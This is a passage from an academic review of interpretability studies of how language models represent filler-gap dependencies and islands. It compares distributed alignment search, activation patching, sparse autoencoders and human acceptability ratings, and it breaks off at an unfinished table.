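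### Directions that fit only their training sentences

DAS avoids the main weakness of probes because it searches for directions that change the output. But it also learns from examples, and what it learns may be specific to them. Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS on Pythia 1B with 200 examples per construction, then tested it on new sentences with the same vocabulary and template, and on their out-of-distribution set, which changes both. The learned directions failed on the out-of-distribution set, and changing the learning rate and training length gave similar results. But activation patching produced a consistent pattern of scores on both sets.

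The DAS results also differed from the patching results on where the processing happens. When the researchers applied DAS to the combined output of a layer's attention heads, it scored lower than patching even on familiar vocabulary, especially in the early and middle layers. A researcher with only the DAS results would therefore have overestimated the role of the later layers. The two methods' results were closer on individual heads, although DAS still scored lower on the unfamiliar sentences.

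DAS faced a harder test than patching. Patching reuses nothing from one set of sentences on the other, so a stable result shows only that the same components matter in both. DAS reuses a fixed direction, so it fails if those components encode their information along a different direction in each set. The failure is good evidence that these directions were not a general filler variable, but the model may still have one that 200 similar sentences were too few to reveal. The vocabulary and the template also changed together, so it's unclear which change caused the failure.

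Boguraev and colleagues responded to this criticism in their multilingual study. They trained directions on sentences like "The man/men near the cabinet", with "is" and "are" as the continuations, and tested them with "has" and "have". For "I know that/what she saw", they replaced the original continuations, "the" and a full stop, with "a" and a comma. They then measured how well directions transferred between languages with the new continuations. They tested four models at three sentence positions, which gave 12 comparisons with each control.

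For agreement, transfer was significantly above both the unrelated phenomena and the random labels in all 12 comparisons. For filler-gap sentences, it was above the unrelated phenomena in all 12, but above the random labels in only 4, three of them at the verb. With the original continuations, it had been above the random labels in all 12. The researchers offer two explanations for the weaker result. They had only seven languages for filler-gap sentences, against twelve for agreement, and they divided each score by the effect within the training language, which was unusually large for filler-gap sentences. The first explanation is plausible, but the second is less convincing because the same division shrinks the random-label scores too.

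This control changes the continuations but not the sentences before them, so a direction could pass it and still depend on the nouns, verbs and layout of the training templates. Transfer to another language replaces every word, but the templates are close translations, and Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that a direction might rely on the model's matching of translated words. They think their results count against this, partly because transfer is stronger between grammatically similar languages. Still, nobody in this exchange has shown that a DAS direction for fillers still works after the kind of change Kumon and Yanaka made. For number agreement, the new labels at least show that the direction doesn't depend on "is" and "are".

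### Directions that create the effect they measure

An exchange might also open up a route to the output that the model never normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has three internal units and simply repeats its input. For an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the network computes

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit = x

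The third unit carries the signal. The first unit is disconnected, meaning that it varies with the input but can't affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is always 0. Now take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source:

- Exchanging the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5.
- Exchanging the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which combines the first two units equally, gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

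Both exchanges produce the source's output, so the DAS training objective would score them equally. But in the second exchange, the difference between the two inputs on the disconnected unit moves the dormant unit to 2, a value it never has on a real input.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They gave it unfinished sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in the middle layers record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this record to pick the other name. An MLP block between the two groups of heads contributes almost nothing. The researchers nevertheless trained a DAS direction for name position inside that block, and another in the residual stream at the same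 layer.

As a check, they also split each direction into a part that can affect later computation and a disconnected part, then repeated the exchange with only the first part. In the table, "preference removed" is the average fall in the model's log-odds preference for the correct name. At 100% the model has no preference left, and above 100% it tends to prefer the wrong name, which is the exchange's intended effect.

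| What the researchers exchanged | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Exchanging the whole MLP state had no useful effect, yet exchanging one direction within it removed almost half of the preference, and most of that effect depended on the direction's disconnected part. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect without its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the MLP direction is an illusion and the residual stream direction is real. They expect similar illusory directions in any MLP block that lies between two components that communicate,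 because so many of an MLP block's directions are disconnected (at least 2,304 of 3,072 internal dimensions in GPT-2 Small).

The developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) applied the check to the third unit of the three-unit network, the unit both sides agree carries the signal. The part of its direction, (0, 0, 1), that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Exchanging along that part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction appears to fail the check.

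This calculation is flawed because the exchange formula assumes a vector of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. When the vector is rescaled to (0, 0.89, 0.45), the output is 5 and the third unit passes. The supposedly illusory direction then passes too, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. The three-unit network is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

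The reply's broader argument is better. Inputs make a representation vary in many ways, and some of that variation can lie in directions that later components ignore. A direction that the model uses may therefore have a disconnected part, so having one doesn't prove that the direction is an illusion. Makelov and colleagues concede that in their own example, rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, so it looks wrong only because of the choice of units. They answer that such a rotation in a real transformer would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP block and the residual stream.

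Wu and colleagues also deny that DAS had found anything in the MLP block. They consider the search a failure because the exchange changed only 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. When they repeated the experiment, the exchange changed about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP block, as the earlier work would predict. They object to the log-odds measure because it can show a large effect when the model's answer stays the same. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, for example, the model loses about half of its preference but still gives the same answer. Makelov and colleagues prefer the graded measure because several components often contribute to the same behavior. If an exchange in each of three components removed half of the preference, the three exchanges together could reverse the answer.

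A second experiment, on factual knowledge, is easier to judge. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction can pass this test just by making the model return the source's answer, whatever the model knows about landmarks. They insist on many training examples and a separate test set. DAS can meet this standard on some tasks. In earlier work by Wu and colleagues on a simple reasoning problem, exchanges gave the predicted answer about 85% of the time, even on inputs unlike the training data.

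The argument about illusions is less of a problem for research on grammar than it first appears, because most of the directions come from the residual stream, where even Makelov and colleagues consider the risk smaller, and researchers test them on sentences held out from training. The argument about measures matters more, because ODDS is open to the same objection.

### Descriptions that fit any network

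DAS rotates the model's internal state before swapping part of it. Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if any transformation is allowed, not just rotations, almost any algorithm fits almost any network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) summarise the conditions for this result in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The network has to solve the task, be large enough for the algorithm to fit inside it, and have layers that are roughly reversible. The paper compares the theorem to an older philosophical argument by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that ordinary physical objects implement every computation under a loose enough definition of implementation.

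One of their examples shows how a description can supply a variable that the system seems to lack. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. Suppose instead that one part of a circuit records whether the first pair matches, another computes the final answer directly from all four objects, and no part is devoted to the second pair.

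An observer can still define a new variable that is 1 when those two parts have the same value and 0 when they differ. This variable always shows whether the second pair matches. For instance, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. On this description the circuit implements the obvious algorithm, but some interventions become complicated. To change the result for the first pair while keeping the result for the second, an experimenter has to replace the rule the circuit uses to compute its answer, whereas ordinarily they could just overwrite one stored value.

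The same thing could happen with a grammatical category. If the state at the verb retains enough information about the earlier words, a sufficiently complicated transformation could itself compute whether the sentence contains a filler. Researchers would then "find" a filler variable regardless of how the model predicts gaps. A single straight direction leaves little room for such computation, so the theorem doesn't undermine the existing studies of grammar, but their conclusions depend partly on the restriction to straight directions. That restriction could also hide a real category, since some small recurrent networks store information in ways that no straight direction captures. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model.

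They answer the theorem by distinguishing between implementing an algorithm and being explained by it. They accept that the circuit implements the obvious algorithm, because the description predicts the result of every intervention it covers. But a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new situations. Suppose a child solves the pairs task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also be able to solve the task with arrows in place of faces. If they can't, the internal state that recorded "same" did so only for a narrower range of objects.

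On this view, the case for a category depends largely on transfer tests. A filler direction learned from questions has some explanatory value if it predicts what happens in clefts, but very little if it only reproduces the behaviour researchers trained it on. There is some evidence that such prediction is possible. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which internal variables, found with linear methods, helped predict how models would perform on new variants of a task.

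This seems the right answer, but it leaves open how far a category should generalise, and linguistic theories differ on that. Researchers therefore need to say which constructions a category should cover before they see the transfer scores.

### Doubts about sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders don't use a researcher's labels, so they can't overfit to them. But they have other problems, two of which Boguraev and colleagues give as reasons for choosing DAS. Heap and colleagues (2025) found interpretable features in transformers with random weights. Leask and colleagues (2025) and Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that features are unstable across training runs.

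The result on untrained transformers matters because these models have learned no grammar but still receive a different vector for each word. A feature that is active on "who" and "what" could therefore come from the words themselves. Recognising a grammatical category in the passages where a feature is active is not enough to show that the model learned the category. A useful control is to train a second autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model and see whether equally convincing features appear.

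If two autoencoders trained on the same model split its representations differently, neither list of features can be treated as the model's own set of categories. This is a problem for studies that count features, such as the comparison of languages by Brinkmann and colleagues, because the number of shared features may depend on the autoencoder's training run. Their main conclusion could still hold, since two autoencoders could divide the information about plural number among different features and both show that English and Spanish share most of it. Repeating the comparison with several autoencoders would test this.

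Interventions on features still have value despite both problems. When Brinkmann and colleagues changed a feature's value, the grammar of a translation changed with it, which is evidence that the feature affected the output, whatever its origin. But the label a person gives the feature adds little to that evidence.

### What a result has to show

Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for saying that an internal state represents something. The state must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent it. Testing whether a state represents a grammatical category requires a different experiment for each condition.

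A probe can meet the first condition if it does clearly better than it would on arbitrary labels or on an untrained model. The second condition requires an intervention. Researchers should choose the direction or set of components in advance, test it on sentences whose words, layout and continuations are all new, and report both how often the answer changes and how far the odds move. If the effect comes from a small part of a component, they should also exchange the whole component. If exchanging the part has an effect but exchanging the whole does not, they need to explain why. One possible reason is that two opposing effects normally cancel out.

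These tests show only that a model uses some variable. Researchers need transfer tests and controls to determine whether that variable covers the same cases as the linguist's category. Weak transfer is more informative when a different method, such as patching, also finds little in common between cases.

The third condition suggests a test based on mistakes. Suppose a model wrongly predicts "him" after "I know who the man liked". If a direction represents the presence of a filler, and the model has failed to detect the filler, its state should be at the position along that direction typical of sentences with "that". Moving the state to the position typical of "who" should then correct the prediction. If the state is already at the "who" position, the mistake must arise elsewhere, perhaps in a later step that fails to use the information. Most of the experiments on grammar can't distinguish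 these cases, because researchers usually select sentences that the model already handles correctly.

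## Questions, relative clauses and clefts: is one filler-gap mechanism shared?

In most syntactic theories, "I know who the man liked" and "It was the boy that the man liked" contain the same dependency, even though they look different. Researchers first looked for this shared structure in language models' behaviour, often using priming, a method psychologists use on people. If reading "The boy threw the ball to the dog" makes "The chef made pasta for the guest" easier to process than "The chef made the guest pasta", the reader probably represents the first sentence as more similar to the second than to the third. *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019) applies this idea to language models by exposing them to sentences of one type and measuring how much their surprisal falls on sentences of another type.

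Boguraev and colleagues describe the behavioural results on filler-gap constructions as mixed. Priming studies found some shared structure, but in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* (2024), LSTMs trained on particular constructions generalised little to others. Boguraev and colleagues instead study the model's internal representations. They use distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn a direction from some constructions, then measure its effect on the rest.

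### Transfer to a construction left out of training

They used three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They tested each direction on 400 sentences per construction in the smallest model and on 96 in the other two. The results were similar at all three sizes, and the numbers below are for the 1.4B model. The minimal pairs are the seven from the first section, cut off just before the word that shows whether there is a gap. That next word depends on the construction:

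| Construction | Next word with a filler | Next word without one |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions (both types) | . | him |
| Main-clause question | ? | him |
| Relative clause | was | him |
| Cleft and topicalization | . | the boy |
| Pseudo-cleft | was | it |

The two controls are subject-verb agreement and transitivity, in which a full stop follows an intransitive verb and an object follows a transitive one.

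Each construction has four templates. The filler is either a person or a thing ("I know what the man built"), and the gap is either in the same clause as the filler or one clause further down ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked"). The gap is always a direct object.

In the single-clause sentences, directions trained on six of the seven constructions had a significantly larger effect on the remaining one than on either control, at all four slots from the filler to the verb. This was true even when the training sentences were about people and the test sentences about things, or the reverse. In the two-clause sentences, it was true at nearly every slot. The result is more convincing because the next word varies across constructions. Pseudo-clefts received some of the strongest transfer, and a direction that only made a full stop more likely would not help with them, because their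 next word is "was".

The study also reports a regression that separates the effect of having seen the construction in training from the effect of matching animacy, that is, whether the filler is a person or a thing in both training and test. Its coefficients give these average scores (the highest log-odds effect over all layers):

| Training data | Filler | "the" | Noun | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
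| Includes the construction, same animacy | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Leaves it out, same animacy | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Includes the construction, other animacy | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| Leaves it out, other animacy | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 6.8 |

Leaving the construction out of training halves the effect at the filler but reduces it by less than a tenth at the verb, where the difference is not statistically significant. We would expect this if the model begins with a representation tied to the particular filler and ends with something closer to an expectation of a gap. The transitivity control is also most informative at the verb, and the directions passed it there.

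At the verb, animacy matters more than the construction. Going from "I know who the man liked" to "I know what the man built" lowers the score from 11.6 to 7.1, although no standard account of filler-gap dependencies distinguishes the two sentences. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in human priming, where a sentence primes another of the same structure more strongly if they share words.

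That comparison suggests a more modest interpretation than separate mechanisms for people and things. The templates change several words along with animacy: "who" becomes "what", "liked" becomes "built", and the object that the direction is trained to suppress changes from "him" to "it". A direction trained to make "him" less likely may simply be worse at doing the same for "it". Researchers could isolate animacy by changing only the filler, for example using "who" or "what" before "the man saw", and scoring both on the same object continuation, such as "the".

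### Constructions that give and constructions that receive

For their second experiment, Boguraev and colleagues trained directions on one construction at a time and tested each on all the others. They turned the scores into a network as follows:

1. Each construction is a node, and an arrow from A to B has a strength equal to the normalised effect on B of a direction learned from A.
2. The researchers choose a threshold and delete every arrow weaker than that.
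3. A construction's out-degree is the share of nodes that its remaining arrows reach, and its in-degree is the share of nodes whose arrows reach it.
4. They repeat this over a range of thresholds, plot each degree against the threshold, and take the area under the curve.

Suppose there were only three constructions, with these invented strengths:

| Direction learned from | Effect on questions | Effect on clefts | Effect on pseudo-clefts |
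|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | – | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Clefts | 0.2 | – | 0.5 |
| Pseudo-clefts | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |

At a threshold of 0.4, questions have arrows to both other constructions and receive none, so their out-degree is 1 and their in-degree is 0. Pseudo-clefts have the opposite values. At 0.7, only the arrow from questions to pseudo-clefts remains, and the out-degree of questions falls to 0.5. Over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the areas under the degree curves are 0.75 outward and 0.15 inward for questions, and 0.2 and 0.7 for pseudo-clefts. Each area equals the average strength of the corresponding arrows, because an arrow counts until the threshold passes its strength. Using all thresholds avoids relying on one arbitrary cut-off. Boguraev and colleagues call a construction with a high outward score a source and one with a high inward score a sink.

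They expected common constructions to be sources and rare ones to be sinks. They estimated how common each construction is by counting its instances in 16,622 parsed sentences from the web. The table adds four grammatical properties they thought might affect transfer.

| Construction | Count | Filler | Auxiliary before subject | Clause sits inside | Fronted for emphasis or topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
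| Relative clause | 504 | wh-word | no | a noun phrase | no |
| Embedded question (both types) | 308 | wh-word | no | a verb phrase | no |
| Main-clause question | 82 | wh-word | yes | – | no |
| Cleft | 20 | unpronounced | no | a verb phrase | yes |
| Pseudo-cleft | 6 | wh-word | no | – | yes |
| Topicalization | 6 | full phrase | no | – | yes |

Rarer constructions tended to receive more transfer, and common ones tended weakly to give more. Boguraev and colleagues infer that embedded questions are frequent enough in training for a model to develop a robust mechanism for them, while rare constructions rely on the mechanisms of similar common ones. This would also explain why embedded questions and relative clauses benefited least when the researchers left them out of training in the first experiment.

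The evidence for the frequency account is thin. It covers only seven constructions, two of which share a count, and two of the counts are as low as six. The counts also come from a small sample of web text rather than from Pythia's training data. Boguraev and colleagues add that transformers may be inherently better at processing some constructions than others, which their experiment could not detect. In a model trained on much less text, Desai and Nair found more transfer from topicalization to questions than the reverse, contrary to the frequency account.

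Grammatical similarity has better support. A second regression estimated how much the score rises when two constructions share a property. Sharing the type of filler raised the score by about 1.5 at the filler slot and 2.1 at "the". Sharing the type of phrase containing the clause had a significant effect at every slot in all three models, reaching about 4.1 at the verb in the 1.4B model. Auxiliary order and the reason for fronting had smaller effects, mostly before the verb.

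The large effect at the verb may partly come from the word the model is predicting next rather than from the grammar. Both types of embedded question and the cleft sit inside a verb phrase, and in all three a full stop follows the gap. If the three constructions that are not embedded also count as matching each other, six pairs of constructions match in what they are embedded in, and three of those six have the same word after the gap. Only four of the other fifteen pairs do. This explanation applies less to the smaller effects at earlier slots, where the model is not yet predicting that word.

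Topicalization is one of two constructions that did not fit the frequency pattern. It is rare but receives little transfer. Boguraev and colleagues explain that it is the only one of the seven whose filler is a full phrase, and that it shares few properties with the common constructions. This is plausible because pseudo-clefts, which are equally rare in the sample but begin with a wh-word as questions do, receive a lot of transfer.

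Relative clauses are the most common of the seven constructions but transfer little to the others. The proposed explanation is again isolation, because they are the only type that sits inside a noun phrase, and the rare constructions that might have benefited front a phrase for emphasis or topic. This is less convincing. By the table, relative clauses share four properties with the three rare constructions taken together, and embedded questions, which are better sources, share only one more, which is that they and clefts both sit inside a verb phrase. With seven constructions, four properties and frequency to choose from, it would be easy to find some explanation for an exception afterwards.

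Another possible explanation is the choice of test sentences. In most pairs, removing the filler changes little else in the sentence. But replacing "who" with "and" in "The boy who the man liked" also makes "the boy" part of a joint subject, as in "The boy and the man liked him". A direction learned from such pairs may partly represent the difference between a relative clause and a coordination, which would not help in a cleft. Researchers could check this by pairing the relative clause with a noun followed by a clause that has no gap, such as "The rumour that the man liked him".

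### Gaps in a lower clause

Linguists treat distance as irrelevant to a filler-gap dependency. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler "who" belongs with "liked", one clause down, by the same rule as in "I know who the man liked". In their third experiment, Boguraev and colleagues applied directions trained on single-clause sentences to two-clause sentences of the same construction.

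The directions worked at "who", "the" and "nurse". Their effect dropped at "said", stayed low over the next words, then recovered gradually and was clearly above the controls at "liked". They worked early on because the model reads from left to right, and nothing before "said" indicates that there will be a second clause. "Said" is a kind of verb that was absent from the sentences used to train these directions. Directions trained on two-clause sentences worked well throughout.

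Boguraev and colleagues conclude from this that the model uses different mechanisms in main and embedded clauses. The data don't support so strong a conclusion, because fully separate mechanisms would not easily explain why there is some transfer at "liked". The dip at "said" may also reflect what the model has to do at that point. In a single-clause sentence, the state at the verb has to signal that a gap comes next, while in the two-clause sentence, the state at "said" has to keep the filler available for later. A single mechanism could include both steps and use a different direction for each. Researchers could test this by taking the direction learned at "man" in the single-clause sentence, where the model also has to keep the filler available, and applying it at "said".

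### Three attention heads

Kumon and Yanaka used activation patching on the same seven constructions to find out which components supply the filler information. Their sentences have more varied wording, with a vocabulary of 4,275 words and several different objects used in place of a gap.

Pythia 1B has 128 attention heads, eight in each of its 16 layers. When the researchers swapped the heads' outputs at the verb one at a time, only a few heads had much effect, chiefly 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer number, counting from zero, then head number). The same heads stood out in all seven constructions, including relative clauses and topicalization. Scores in the residual stream at the verb also began to rise sharply around layer 7, as expected if these heads deliver the information. The control task on capital cities gave a different pattern.

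The three heads also stood out in 20 natural sentences with embedded questions, drawn from the web text collection that Boguraev and colleagues used for their counts. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B and Gemma 3 1B and 12B each had a small set of heads that served all the constructions. These heads came earlier in models with more layers. In the Gemma models, relative clauses had higher scores than the other constructions.

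Boguraev and Mahowald used DAS on GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B and found a similar split between attention and MLP blocks. Directions in the attention output had their effect before directions in the MLP blocks did, which suggests that attention moves the filler information and the MLP blocks then process it. This agreement matters because they used a different method and mostly different models.

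The patching result makes it less likely that relative clauses have their own mechanism, one of the explanations Boguraev and colleagues considered for why relative clauses showed weak transfer. However, Kumon and Yanaka judged similarity by comparing maps of scores and gave no numerical measure of it. The heads could also carry somewhat different information in each construction, which patching can't detect.

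Next, the researchers tested whether the heads matter for ordinary grammatical judgements. They multiplied the output of all three by a constant, between 0.8 and 1.5, and measured accuracy on BLiMP, using only pairs whose two sentences have the same number of tokens. (A difference in length would affect the probabilities by itself.) The gains went well beyond filler-gap sentences:

| BLiMP sentences | Effect of strengthening the three heads |
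|---|---|
| Filler-gap dependencies | Better, or unchanged where accuracy was already near its ceiling |
| Agreement across a prepositional phrase or relative clause | Better |
| Other subject-verb agreement | No improvement |
| Islands, negative polarity items, quantifiers, binding (which noun a pronoun can refer to) | Noticeably better |

In most of the filler-gap sets with room for improvement, accuracy rose steadily with the constant, though in one set it was higher at 0.8 than at the normal value of 1. It improved for gaps in subject position, gaps after prepositions, and gaps far from their fillers. Kumon and Yanaka had identified the heads using only direct-object gaps, so these gains suggest that the heads contribute to filler-gap dependencies more widely. The same heads also help over longer distances, which complicates the claim that different clauses have separate mechanisms.

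SyntaxGym, a smaller benchmark that compares probabilities at particular words, gave broadly similar results. The researchers also tried HANS, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another and includes many pairs designed to mislead a model that relies on shared words. In an instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, multiplying that model's own filler-gap heads by 1.5 raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, a small gain on a test where guessing gives about 50%. Strengthening an equal number of other heads would be a useful comparison for all three benchmarks, because the gains on BLiMP were so broad that a general increase in the influence of earlier words might explain some of them.

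### Why the heads help agreement when the direction does not

The two experiments change different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Changing the filler-gap direction has little effect on the choice between "is" and "are", but strengthening the filler-gap heads improves that choice in sentences like "The author next to the senators is good".

An attention head can pass on more than one kind of information. Suppose one of the three heads writes two signals at the verb: a filler signal of strength 2 along direction a, and a number signal of strength 3 along a perpendicular direction n:

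head's output = 2a + 3n

Multiplying the head's output, 2a + 3n, by 1.5 gives 3a + 4.5n. This strengthens both signals, so a weak signal from a distant subject can outweigh the plural noun next to the verb. An exchange along a replaces the 2 with the source's value and leaves 3n unchanged. Both phenomena would then depend on the head, but only one would depend on the direction a.

The design of the agreement control makes a failure to transfer even more likely. Both members of the pair "The boy/boys that the man liked" contain a relative clause with a gap, so they should have about the same position along a pure filler direction, and swapping those positions should change nothing. The control shows that the direction does not also carry number, but it can't show whether the two phenomena use the same heads.

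Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may have a more general function in tracking hierarchical structure. Part of their effect on agreement may be indirect, because a model that processes a relative clause better is also better at finding the subject outside it. But agreement also improved across prepositional phrases such as "next to the senators", which contain no filler, so this can't be the whole explanation. The gains on islands, binding and negative polarity items are also evidence of a more general function, but not necessarily one specific to hierarchy, since heads that simply fetch information from related words earlier in the sentence might produce the same gains.

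Researchers could check whether the three heads carry grammatical number by patching them in agreement sentences without relative clauses and by training a number direction on their output. If they carry it, patching them should switch the model's prediction between "is" and "are", and the number direction should differ from the filler direction.

### How well the mechanism matches the category

There is little doubt about the first two of the three strengths of match. Exchanging a filler direction's values between sentences with and without fillers has an effect, so the values must differ and the information is readable. The model also uses the information, because the exchange shifts the next word it predicts in all seven constructions, and strengthening the heads that deliver the information improves its judgements on sentences from an independent benchmark.

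Whether the boundaries match depends on the level of detail. Pythia 1B's attention heads group together everything in the linguists' category and probably a good deal more, since strengthening them also helped with long-distance agreement, binding and negative polarity items. At the level of directions, all seven constructions share something that the controls lack, but how much they share varies with animacy (or the words that go with it), the type of filler, and the clause that contains the gap. A direction learned from one kind of sentence is therefore narrower than the category. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar mismatch between layers and neurons for agreement in XLNet.

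The evidence so far fits both a generative and a constructionist description. A generative linguist could cite the shared attention heads as evidence that the model has one dependency with several surface forms, while a construction grammarian could cite the transfer network, in which each construction is partly independent but shares some of its mechanism with related constructions. The evidence does rule out seven unrelated mechanisms, and a single direction that works equally well for every construction is very unlikely.

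### Noisy rules or fuzzy categories

Boguraev and colleagues offer two explanations for the imperfect transfer. The model may have learned the human rule imperfectly, so that differences in wording or sentence type disturb a process that should not depend on them. Or the category may be fuzzy in people too. Nearly all syntactic theories allow exceptions, and speakers vary and make errors. If so, it would be a mistake to measure the model against a cleaner category than any speaker has.

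Evidence from humans supports both a shared category and differences within it. *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models* cites experiments in which people were sensitive to gaps in questions, clefts and sentences like "The book was tough to read", but notes that English relative clauses vary. *Structural Persistence in Language Models* (2021) reviews work on priming, which occurs even without shared words or meaning, so people must represent some structure abstractly. But priming is stronger for rare constructions than common ones, and shared words increase it.

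The resemblance between people and the models is suggestive, particularly for shared words, but the frequency effects are harder to compare. According to the source and sink account, models use their knowledge of common constructions to process rare ones. Stronger priming from a rare construction to another instance of itself doesn't show that people do the same. Graded priming in people also doesn't establish that the category itself is graded, because memory or attention acting on a uniform rule could produce the same effect.

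The measurement may also be noisy. If DAS finds a direction that is partly specific to its training sentences, as it did in Kumon and Yanaka's test on new vocabulary and templates, transfer will be imperfect even in a model with one uniform filler variable. The uniform pattern of heads is compatible with this explanation. Before comparing models with people, researchers would have to show that the differences between constructions persist with new vocabulary and new next words.

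Boguraev and colleagues suggest testing whether people show more priming between constructions that share the properties in their regression. An experiment with all seven constructions could measure priming in both directions for every pair and compare the results with the model's transfer scores. If people showed the same pattern as the model, with pseudo-clefts benefiting most and topicalization and relative clauses as outliers, that would considerably strengthen the fuzzy-category reading. If all pairs primed each other about equally, the unevenness in the transfer scores would more likely come from the model or the method.

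## Extraction from coordinated phrases: a constraint that comes in degrees

Researchers need human judgements of the same sentences to find out whether a model's unevenness resembles people's, and they have such judgements for one type of island. "I know what she hates art and loves" is understandable but sounds wrong to most English speakers, while "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine. In both sentences, "and" joins two verb phrases and the gap is in the second.

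Ross's 1967 account of islands includes a rule for such cases, the coordinate structure constraint. It forbids extracting (moving) a phrase from only one of the parts that "and" joins. Extraction from every part is acceptable, as in "I know what she bought and ate". The rule correctly excludes "hates art and loves", but as stated it also excludes the acceptable "looked down and saw".

Fergus, Belluck and colleagues (2025), in *Islands Result from Clash of Functions*, measured how acceptable such sentences are. They wrote 46 sentences like "She woke up and thought of a great solution" and turned each into a question, "What did she wake up and think of?" The study had 442 participants, and about twenty of them rated each question from 1 (completely unnatural) to 7 (perfectly natural). The ratings varied by degrees. They did so again in a larger study of 96 sentences, Fergus and Goldberg's *Combined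 Constructions Must be Compatible*, where the questions' average ratings ran from 1.67 to 6.33. The original statements averaged 6.45, so the low ratings came from the extraction and not from odd combinations of verbs.

Middling ratings are awkward for a categorical theory, in which the grammar either allows a sentence or doesn't. Its defenders can attribute them to memory load, or to averaging, since a mean of 4 may come from ten people who accept the sentence and ten who reject it. They can also say that the acceptable sentences have a different structure, but then they need an independent way to predict which sentences will be acceptable.

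Fergus and colleagues propose that extraction is acceptable to the extent that the two phrases describe a single complex event. A question puts one thing in the foreground, which clashes with a list of two equally prominent events. They measured whether the phrases described a single event by asking people directly and by comparing negations with "and" and "or". "Or" sounds better when the sentence denies two separate things, as in "She doesn't like to drink gin or eat steak", but "and" is fine when it denies one event, as in "She didn't wake up and think of a great solution". Both measures predicted the questions' acceptability ratings.

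### What earlier models learned about islands

Islands interest linguists partly because children seem to learn them without being told which sentences are impossible. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) cites evidence that children are sensitive to some islands by age three. If a model with no built-in grammar learned the same limits from a similar amount of text, that would weaken the argument that children need innate knowledge of them.

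The results for models depend on how much text they were trained on. The large LSTMs that Wilcox and colleagues tested in 2018 had learned that a clause with "whether" is an island, as in "I know what the guide said whether the lion devoured yesterday". *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies* (2019) found no such effect in three recurrent models trained on less text. Those models seemed to treat a clause attached to a noun as an island, but the result was inconclusive. They generally failed to carry the expectation of a gap into embedded clauses of any kind, so they may have appeared to obey the constraint only because they had lost track of the filler.

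*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* reports that larger pretrained models capture many island effects but miss known exceptions, including sentences with a gap in every joined part. Models trained on 10 to 100 million words, roughly what a child hears, failed on "whether"-type islands and on islands in adjunct clauses, though the tests were stricter. "Looked down and saw" is also an exception to an island constraint, so it tests models on a kind of case they have handled poorly.

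### Comparing models with people

Boguraev and Mahowald took the human ratings from Fergus and colleagues and turned the questions into embedded ones, such as "I know what she baked cookies and won". They kept 33 of the 46 questions. The rest used a question word other than "what" or continued after the gap, and a left-to-right model can't take that continuation into account at the gap.

They scored each phrase with the surprisal formula from the first section, which they call the wh-licensing score. Here "the" is the continuation without a gap and the full stop is the continuation with one. These invented surprisals, in bits, show how it works:

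| Beginning | "the" | "." |
|---|---|---|
| I know what she looked down and saw | 6 | 2 |
| I know that she looked down and saw | 2 | 5 |
| I know what she baked cookies and won | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| I know that she baked cookies and won | 2 | 5 |

- looked down and saw: (6 − 2) − (2 − 5) = 4 + 3 = 7
- baked cookies and won: (2.5 − 2) − (4.5 − 5) = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1

In the acceptable sentence, "what" makes the model assign a much lower probability to an object and a much higher one to a full stop. In the unacceptable sentence, "what" changes these probabilities little, as would happen if the model no longer predicted a gap.

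The researchers averaged the score over 400 minimal pairs per phrase, in 25 models with between 70 million and 9 billion parameters. Its correlation with the human ratings was between 0.54 and 0.80, so it accounts for roughly 30% to 64% of the variation, depending on the model. They then examined the insides of three small models. These are some of the scores:

| Phrase | Human rating | GPT-2 | Pythia 410M | Qwen2 0.5B |
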